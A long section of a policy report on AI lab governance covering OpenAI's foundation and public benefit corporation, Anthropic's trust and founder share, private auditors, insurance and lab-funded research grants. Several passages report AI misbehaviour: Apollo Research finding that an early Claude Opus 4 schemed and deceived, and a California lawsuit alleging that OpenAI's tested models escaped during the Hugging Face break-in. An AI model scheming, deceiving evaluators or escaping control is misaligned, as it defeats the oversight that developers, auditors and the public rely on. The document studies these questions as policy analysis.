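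The last of these terms is much stricter than Delaware's duty to balance, but it covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the term doesn't explicitly extend to other decisions in which profit and mission could conflict, such as lobbying. When OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability, its directors could probably weigh shareholders' interests as the directors of any other PBC could.

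The agreement also gives the public a representative. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". OpenAI must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year and meet regularly with California officials. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its special rights. California can't veto such a change under the agreement, but it can go to court. Members of the public can only ask an attorney general to act.

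The only report Delaware requires from PBCs is one to shareholders every two years, so OpenAI's public reports depend on the memorandum. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) instead presents annual public reporting as a general duty of PBCs. The article's main finding is that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped "safely" from its description of the mission. The OpenAI Charter still commits the company to long-term safety, and the PBC has to publish the Charter and use it as its principles, but the Charter isn't part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

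### Who controls OpenAI in practice?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They had the legal authority to fire him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and main investor.

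The current boards are less likely to clash because they share most of their members. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review that critics published a year after the restructuring. If the foundation considered removing the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, most of the people voting would be judging their own conduct.

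The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and the committee in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second director who wasn't on the PBC's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That is some evidence of independence, but a director's opinions are not the "externally verifiable behavior and results" by which he thinks outsiders should judge AI developers.

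The committee's resources matter as much as its membership. *Not For Private Gain* argues that part-time directors can't oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and expert advisers. It also notes that a September 2024 document defining the committee's powers was not public. The memorandum entitles the foundation to reasonable help from the PBC's employees. It does not require the foundation to staff the committee properly, although the *Report Card* says it does.

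The *Report Card* says that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs one of OpenAI's partner companies. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owned 26% of the PBC when the restructuring closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. A spreadsheet that circulated in April 2026 listed Microsoft at 26.79% and SoftBank at 11.66%, according to Particle.news, and the foundation at 25.8%, according to Parameter. These figures are uncertain because someone reconstructed the spreadsheet from filings and other sources. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* valued the foundation's stake at more than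 $180 billion after the 2026 funding round. If the stake was worth little more than that, it was about 21% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, so the size of the foundation's stake affects control. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the foundation opposed a removal, its opponents would need about 90% of all the other shares if it held 26%, or about 84% if it held 21%.

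The foundation also has a financial reason to want fast growth. It holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee's decisions towards releasing models quickly.

No court has decided whether OpenAI's turn towards profit broke its founding commitments. Musk, who gave the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Greg Brockman, and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). The ruling leaves OpenAI's structure in place. Musk said he would appeal (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026).

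### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission the way Delaware's and California's supervise OpenAI's. It relies on a body it designed, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, which let the trustees choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. They now elect four of seven directors and can remove those four.

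In October 2026, Anthropic's filing to go public revealed a second source of control. The seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. Each founder has one vote on how the share is voted, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the founders own only about 10% of Anthropic.

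The trust picks the majority of the board, and the founders pick the other three directors. Even if all public investors agree, they can't outvote the trust or the founders. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth, but it leaves outsiders with little say if the trustees and founders make a bad decision together. In the original design, the trustees chose their own successors.

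Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders' power ends if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which would make a hostile takeover harder. The trust's power has no end date, but Fortune noted that Anthropic can amend it.

Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from its rule on independent nominating committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Its board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

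### One delay under four structures

Suppose a listed company has told investors to expect $5 billion in revenue this quarter, most of it from a new model. Two weeks before the release, the safety team finds that the model can sometimes help people break into industrial control systems. A fix would take three months, so the company would miss its target. The directors study the team's findings and have no conflicts of interest.

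| Structure | Who could challenge a delay? | Who could challenge a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Any shareholder in court; a majority of votes could replace the board | The same people |
| PBC | Holders of 2% or $2 million in court; a majority of votes could replace the board | The same people |
| OpenAI, once listed | Holders of 2% or $2 million in court, but not on grounds of lost profit; a two-thirds vote could remove some directors | The safety committee, the foundation, the attorneys general and the same shareholders |
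| Anthropic | Holders of $2 million in court; the trust, by replacing directors | The same people |

In an ordinary corporation, the directors could probably defend either choice. Courts rarely second-guess an informed board with no conflicts of interest, and the directors could argue that a delay protects the company from lawsuits and lost customers. Their defense would be weaker if they admitted that the delay would never pay for itself. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against directors of Craigslist who had openly defended the site's community mission at the expense of shareholder value.

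PBC status would let the directors give that reason openly. It would also let them release the model, because the same deference protects a board that gives more weight to revenue. People who depend on those industrial systems couldn't challenge the release as a breach of the balancing duty.

At OpenAI, the directors would have to ignore the revenue target, because the choice is plainly about safety. The safety committee could stop the release directly. If it didn't, the attorneys general could argue that the foundation's directors had failed in their duty, but would need evidence of how those directors decided. The case would also probably take much longer than the three-month fix.

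Anthropic's trust would have to act through the board. It could replace the four directors it elects, and they could then dismiss the chief executive, but the trust can't dismiss him itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trustees would have to act within two weeks, before the model became public. A shareholder with $2 million in stock could sue over the release, but the court would apply the same deferential test as it would to any other PBC.

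### Permission and duty

The best argument for including these forms in AI policy is that they protect boards that want to be cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Shareholders who bought the stock after reading that have little ground to complain if Anthropic delays a model. This protection is especially useful while nobody can measure some of the most serious risks well enough to write them into law, because a board can act on a worry that a regulator couldn't yet prove.

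But Delaware law permits a PBC to delay a model without requiring it to, so a PBC that never delays one can comply as fully as one that delays several. Directors of ordinary corporations already have wide discretion, so the PBC form adds only a little. Protection from investors doesn't guarantee restraint either. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, an ordinary corporation, and can use it to spend more on AI as easily as to slow down. If lawmakers rewarded companies simply for being PBCs, as OpenAI's call to "encourage" such structures might lead them to do, xAI would have qualified in 2023 and could have given up its PBC status a year later.

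The objection is weaker against OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, because that rule does impose a duty. OpenAI accepted the rule when it needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. They have no similar leverage over a company that was never a charity, so extending the rule to other labs would take legislation. As a step in that direction, the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen have proposed that corporate law require board-level AI safety committees. The White House Accord also calls for board committees, but only as a voluntary commitment. A legal requirement would have to give the committee access to staff and test results, and give someone outside the company the power to enforce it. Otherwise a board could comply by appointing two directors who were friendly to management and met twice a year.

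These structures matter if they change what a company does when safety and revenue conflict. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. To test such a promise, outsiders would need to know what the safety staff recommended before each major release, what a delay was expected to cost, and whether the trust or the safety committee ever disagreed with management. A delay would be weak evidence of commitment to the mission if it also gave engineers time to fix an unreliable product.

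Outsiders would also need to compare the PBCs with Google and Meta, which are ordinary corporations. If those companies delayed comparable models just as often, the legal form would probably not be the reason for the PBCs' restraint. The record of a committee that had never blocked anything would be harder to interpret, because managers might have fixed every problem before asking for approval. Not For Private Gain therefore proposes that the attorneys general require OpenAI's safety committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision.

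Some of this evidence may emerge in court. In November 2026 California sued the foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and missed signs that they had escaped. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to companies of any legal form. But if the case reaches discovery, California could ask what the safety committee knew about those tests and whether it tried to stop them.

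## Can competing auditors and insurers make AI safer?

Private auditors could make frontier AI safer, but probably only if the labs neither choose them nor pay them directly. California's new laws on AI auditors let the labs do both. Insurers can price everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, but they have little evidence for pricing a catastrophe and too little capital to cover one.

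### Regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described a market for AI regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, and the two developed the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more of it, but they don't answer to the public, and their main AI management standard leaves each business to set its own objectives. Hadfield and Clark would divide the work differently:

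1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators whose methods seem able to achieve that outcome.
3. Every AI company in the field has to hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements and monitors the company. The government can authorise it to collect fines.
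5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but every licensed regulator would have to achieve the same outcome in protecting the public. This works only if the government can tell whether they have achieved it, because otherwise the cheapest regulator may be the one that checks least.

Hadfield and Clark's main example for frontier models is the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. The government would license companies to attack models to find their weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. To keep its licence, a company would have to show a panel of experts that its methods justify "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. A government can compare road safety regulators by counting accidents, but it can't wait for biological attacks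 to compare red-teamers, so the panel would have to judge their methods directly. The government would therefore need much of the expertise it had hoped to find in the market. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach would reduce the need for technical staff in government but not remove it.

Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three AI companies would be too few to sustain competition among regulators. There are about five large frontier companies, which isn't much better. Five regulators would have one client each on average, and a regulator with one client would depend on keeping it. Hadfield and Clark expect governments to find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but that advantage disappears when there are only five companies.

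### Certification in return for legal protection

Policy researcher Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to certify AI developers. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. In return for being certified, developers would gain protection from tort suits, in which victims seek compensation for harm, when someone else misused their models. A developer would stay liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

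Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and he thinks developers should have similar protection because people can misuse intelligence in almost any way. Without it, he expects judges and juries with no expertise to write the first real safety standards, in whatever order accident cases reach them. The comparison is limited because a phone company can't easily screen calls for fraud, but a lab can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack and train it to refuse.

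Developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission found a certifier negligent, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every client of that certifier would lose its legal protection. A careful lab would therefore avoid a certifier known to be lax. But if one certifier served three of the five large labs, revoking its licence would expose two of them to lawsuits over the third one's failure. The labs would know that the commission might hesitate to do that.

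### What California enacted

California's SB 813 initially offered developers a more generous version of the same bargain. The March 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers, and let developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage by showing that a certifier had approved the model. The only exception was intentional misconduct, so the bill would have protected even reckless developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful. It also pointed out that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views were his own.

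Legislators first reduced the defence to a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, and later removed it. Governor Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore present the audit as evidence of care, and a victim can presumably use a critical audit to argue that the developer was careless.

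The law bars these organisations from accepting fees that depend on the result, so a developer can't pay extra for a good report. But it lets them accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, and that company can hire a different assessor the next year.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, covers a wider group. From 2029, only state-registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators relaxed one of the bill's independence rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Auditors also may not review their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

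| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What does the developer gain? | Compliance with the law | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | Evidence to use in court |
| What can the government do about a bad auditor? | Suspend or revoke its licence | Revoke its licence, which ends the protection of all its clients | End its designation or remove it from the register |

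Anthropic joined OpenAI in supporting the two laws, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*, but much of the wider industry did not. BSA, a software trade association, argued that the state should decide where it needs independent verification before it regulates the verifiers. Other trade groups had opposed AB 1405 because they said AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no professional standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A state that accepted both arguments could never start, because it would need qualified auditors before it could require audits, and would have to require audits before it could qualify auditors. California has started by regulating auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to hire them from 2028.

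Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that moved several deadlines up to 2027, according to Mondaq, and asked experts whether auditors should work on site at the labs. Their advice was due on 16 November.

### Who checks the labs in 2026

Only a few organisations examine frontier models in depth. METR, which investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, measures how well models complete long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its developers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which published *Frontier AI Auditing*, develops standards for audits but doesn't carry them out. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Several insurers also test AI products before covering them, including Munich Re and two newer companies, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting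 Company (AIUC).

| Organisation | Who pays | What access it gets |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors. It has taken free model access and computing credits from labs, but no fees for evaluations | Whatever each lab agrees to, sometimes including a model's private reasoning |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial contracts | Early versions of some models before release |
| AVERI | Donors, including Fathom and AIUC | None, because it doesn't test models |
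| Insurers | Customers, through premiums | What the customer discloses, plus tests of the product |

METR takes no fees from the labs, but it isn't fully independent of them, because they can still withhold access or consent to publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information and required it to get approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing the report. AVERI has a different problem. It defines what a good audit is, but some of its funding comes from a would-be certifier and an insurer, both of which could profit from demand for audits.

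One case suggests that an evaluator can criticise a lab and keep working with it. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published the advice, said that it had since fixed much of the problem, and had Apollo test a later model the same year. But Anthropic had chosen to commission the test, and it could more easily be open about a version it wasn't going to sell. A bad verdict on a finished model, days before its release, would strain the relationship more.

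### What an honest report costs

A hypothetical example shows why that strain matters. Suppose a lab pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor finds a serious problem. If the auditor reports it, there is a 50% chance that the lab will replace the auditor. If the auditor passes the model anyway, there is a 5% chance that it will be caught and have to pay a $10 million penalty.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a false pass |
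|---|---|---|
| The lab chooses its auditor | 50% × $2 million = $1 million | 5% × $10 million = $0.5 million |
| A public body assigns auditors at random and pays them | $0 | 5% × $10 million = $0.5 million |
| The lab chooses, but spot checks catch 20% of false passes | 50% × $2 million = $1 million | 20% × $10 million = $2 million |

When the lab chooses its auditor, honesty costs the auditor twice as much as a false pass. Random assignment makes honesty cheaper without higher penalties, because the lab can no longer punish the auditor by leaving. This works even if the assignment is imperfect, as long as the auditor's chance of losing the client stays below 25%. A regulator could also let the lab choose and make honesty cheaper by either catching more than 10% of false passes or raising the penalty above $20 million.

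These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. An auditor that loses a client also saves the cost of the work, so if only a quarter of the fee is profit, an honest report costs $0.25 million and the auditor does better by reporting honestly, even when the lab chooses its auditor. But the loss could also be larger, because a client may stay for many years and other labs may avoid an auditor known to be strict. If the auditor worked for all five potential clients, and each of the other four had a 10% chance of leaving after the bad report, the expected loss in fees would rise from $1 million to $1.8 million.

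Random assignment also doesn't stop auditors from doing too little work. An auditor on a fixed fee could save $1 million by running half the tests, truthfully report that it found nothing, and face the same small risk of a penalty. So someone has to check the auditor's work as well as protect its income.

### Polluting factories in India and mortgage bonds in New York

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried both remedies at once. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. The trial covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. Chance put 233 of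 them in the new system, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

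Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Duflo and colleagues also found that factories polluted less under the new system, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than differences in the auditors' characters.

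This is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and that a regulator can fix the problem. But the four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. The factories also cleaned up because they feared the state's pollution regulator, which could shut them down. A truthful AI audit would have less effect where the worst penalty is a fine of a few million dollars.

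The biggest difference is that AI risks can be harder to measure than chimney emissions. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. A second evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model writes working cyberattacks, but two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model might escape human control. Spot checks could therefore catch an auditor who faked or skipped a test much more easily than one who interpreted the results too generously.

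The number of clients also matters. The researchers could see patterns in what auditors reported because there were hundreds of factories. Five AI labs, each audited once a year, would take almost a century to produce 473 audits. A regulator that rechecked a fifth of each year's audits would recheck one.

Credit-rating agencies are a closer parallel to AI auditors, because they depended on a small group of large clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 firms had arranged about 80% of the subprime mortgage deals it sampled, so an agency that displeased one of them stood to lose a lot of business. Senate investigators later found that the agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90% of the top ratings they gave subprime mortgage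 bonds from 2006 and 2007. Hadfield and Clark add that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and that no government body formally oversaw them. An agency therefore faced almost no penalty for rating a bond too highly.

The case also shows how hard it is to change who picks the auditor. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to new bonds. The final law only required the commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. Wrong ratings at least became obvious when borrowers stopped paying. An AI auditor could pass dangerous models for years without any visible failure, so a regulator could learn very little from its reputation.

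### Testing Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic's June framework addresses what it calls "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. It requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, but doesn't specify whether their fees count. Anthropic also suggests several optional safeguards, three of which can be tested against the same calculation.

**Pooled funding.** The government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators. This changes nothing if the lab still chooses the evaluator, because an evaluator that loses the client loses the $2 million whoever pays it. Pooled funding therefore needs random assignment to work. Five labs that controlled the fund together could cut off a strict evaluator's funding more thoroughly than any one of them could alone, so a compulsory levy under public control would be safer than a voluntary industry fund.

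**Evaluator ratings.** An agency could grade evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Suppose a false pass brought a 30% chance of a downgrade that cost the evaluator $2 million in lost work. This would raise the expected cost of a false pass by $0.6 million to $1.1 million, just above the $1 million cost of honesty. Ratings could therefore help even where labs choose their evaluators, and an agency can grade reasoning without waiting for a disaster. But a well-written report can still be wrong, so the agency would have to repeat some of the tests.

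**Random assignment.** Anthropic proposes assigning highly rated evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. This is the strongest of the three remedies, but it needs a large enough pool. If three evaluators qualify and conflicts of interest rule out two of them for a given lab, only one is left to choose. Such conflicts will be common because so many evaluation staff have worked at the labs. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI.

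The alternative is government testing, which Anthropic's framework also allows for. Civil servants don't lose a client after an unfavorable report. But they are unlikely to be penalized for a false pass, and they may come under pressure from officials who want American companies to release models quickly. If a single agency did all the testing, one mistake in its methods would affect every lab.

The Gujarat design suggests having private evaluators run most of the tests and CAISI repeat a random sample of them. Even if the repeat tests caught only one false pass in five, a false pass would cost an evaluator twice as much as an honest report. CAISI could do this with far fewer staff than testing every model would take. Neither California's laws nor the Illinois audit requirement calls for such repeat tests, and the White House Accord doesn't specify who would check its external auditors.

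### Why insurers struggle with catastrophes

Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents because they have to pay for them. They can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which set safety standards for electrical goods. They could do this because fires were common, mostly small and mostly independent of one another, so insurers could learn within a few years which buildings were likely to burn.

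Insurers already cover some AI losses. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, has agents tested against it and arranges insurance for companies that pass. Armilla's policies cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, and Munich Re has sold similar cover since 2018. Their customers are mainly businesses that sell or use AI products. If a thousand of these businesses buy cover from an insurer and a few dozen make claims each year, the insurer can learn which safeguards work and set its prices accordingly.

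Catastrophes give insurers almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a frontier lab might cause a $100 billion disaster. The fair premium, before any costs or profit, is the size of the loss multiplied by its yearly probability:

| Yearly chance for each lab | Fair premium per lab | Chance that five labs go 20 years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 90% |
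| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 99% |

Twenty years without a disaster would be decent evidence against the highest figure, but it would hardly help an insurer choose between $100 million and $10 million. Models also change every few months, so a clean record for old models is weak evidence about new ones. If the right premium were $100 million, an insurer covering all five labs would collect $500 million a year and need 200 years of premiums to pay a single claim.

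The losses might not be independent either. If thousands of companies use the same model, one flaw could cause thousands of claims in a week. Insurers normally rely on only a few customers having losses at the same time, and they can't rely on that when all their customers depend on one supplier.

Insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. A month later, it reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. A $300 million policy would pay 0.3% of a $100 billion loss, and the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the rest. If such a loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected payout is $300,000 a year, which might justify hiring one engineer to inspect the lab.

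Legal uncertainty makes insurance even harder to price. Ball describes how unpredictable court awards caused an insurance crisis in the United States in the 1980s, when vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and even local governments struggled to find cover. This is part of the argument for legal protection. But a developer that can't be sued over misuse has no need to insure against it, so a safe harbour like Ball's would remove the incentive to be careful in order to get lower premiums. California kept that incentive by leaving liability in place, at least for losses small enough to insure.

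Since 1957 the US Price-Anderson Act has required nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, which is also the limit of their liability. A similar pool for AI would give each lab a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear industry spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors, while five labs would owe about $3 billion each for the same total. In a $100 billion disaster, someone else would have to cover the other $84 billion.

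## Whom do the labs fund to study AI and its policy?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay think tanks, university economists and safety researchers to study AI, and usually choose both the recipients and the range of questions. They have promised far more money for research on jobs and the economy than for research on how governments should regulate the labs. Recipients mostly control their own methods, but economists who use OpenAI's data have to coordinate publication with the company.

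| Type | Programme | Money | Timing | Who selects | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy grants | OpenAI industrial policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits | Awarded August 2026, for six months | OpenAI | Work must engage with an idea in OpenAI's April paper |
| Safety fellowships | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly stipend and computing | September 2026 to February 2027 | OpenAI | A substantial output; no access to internal systems |
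| Safety fellowships | Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Four months; running since early 2025 | Anthropic | Project must fit Anthropic's priorities |
| Economic research | OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | Two to 12 months; first group named August 2026 | OpenAI | Confidentiality agreement; publication coordinated with OpenAI |
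| Economic research | Anthropic Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million in total | Agenda published July 2026 | Anthropic | Institutions only; nothing below $1 million |
| Company foundation | OpenAI Foundation | $250 million for economic work; over $130 million for "AI resilience" | Announced in mid-2026 | The foundation | Vary by grant |
| Pooled fund | AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Since 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, formerly the Meridian Institute | First round covered released models only |
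| Pooled fund | Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Since July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Research on keeping AI under human control |

The largest sums in the table are commitments, not money that researchers have already received. API credits are prepaid use of a company's models, so they probably cost the company less than their face value.

### OpenAI's August 2026 grants

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI announced 14 grants for projects in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives only the total funding, which averages about $71,000 in cash and up to $71,000 in credits per project. The projects last six months, so the average cash award would cover one researcher costing $143,000 a year. The 14 cash awards total about a quarter of what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying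 from January to September.

More than 400 people and organisations responded to the call, which implies an acceptance rate of about 3.5%. The true rate may be higher, because some of them may have only sent comments on the April paper. OpenAI also reported "more than 400 responses" on 9 June, when it closed its inbox for those comments but was still accepting grant applications. If half of the 400 had sent only comments, OpenAI would have funded 7% of the applicants.

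The recipients differ widely in politics and expertise. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is working with the Urban Institute on a bipartisan commission about AI and jobs. The Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats, will design benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. A public hospital in São Paulo will test an AI system that organises patients' records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, best known for its work on weapons of mass destruction, will examine whether countries can legally share information about AI and biological risks.

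OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required all applicants to identify the specific proposal in the company's April paper that their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". In April the company had offered to support work on "these and related policy ideas", which sounds broader. The word "challenge" leaves room for disagreement, and the Tax Foundation could well conclude that taxing capital more heavily would do more harm than good. But a team that thought OpenAI was asking the wrong questions would have struggled to write an eligible application.

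OpenAI funded a narrower range of topics than its paper covered. None of the 14 summaries describes a study of the audits or public-interest corporate structures that the paper called for, and no project deals with liability or federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI may have rejected good applications on these subjects or received none. A list of the topics of rejected applications would help outsiders tell which.

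One of the topics it did fund directly affects OpenAI's business. The Abundance Institute will compare how states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres. This also matters to the public because households share the same grid, but OpenAI would benefit from policies that make power plants quicker to build.

### A critic that received a grant

The Institute for Security and Technology published Khan's critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint on 18 June, ten days before applications closed. In August the institute received one of the 14 grants. It will define uncontrolled recursive self-improvement, choose signs for detecting it, and work out when labs and governments should respond. The project addresses one of the missing measurements Khan had identified.

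The award shows that public criticism did not disqualify an applicant. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI welcomes criticism in general, because Khan mainly asked what it would take to make the blueprint work, which is the kind of criticism a company can use. It is also poor evidence that OpenAI bought friendlier treatment from the institute, because the critique came before the award and an average grant of $71,000 would be only 4% of the institute's annual grant income. Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology* counts $8.9 million in grants from 13 funders between 2020 and 2024, or about $1.8 million a year.

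The Institute for Security and Technology has taken technology companies' money before. It says Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have supported its work on ransomware. Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, it accepts money only from donors who do not try to influence its research or recommendations, and it publishes their names. Such a policy protects a project's conclusions better than the choice of projects, since a donor can decline to fund a subject.

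Khan described the June critique as the first in a series on the labs' proposals, with Anthropic's framework next, so readers will be able to compare how the institute treats the two companies after the grant. More immediately, OpenAI is now paying for a definition that regulators might one day apply to it, the kind of influence over benchmarks that Khan had warned about. If CAISI wanted to use the definition, researchers without lab funding could review it first.

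### Economists

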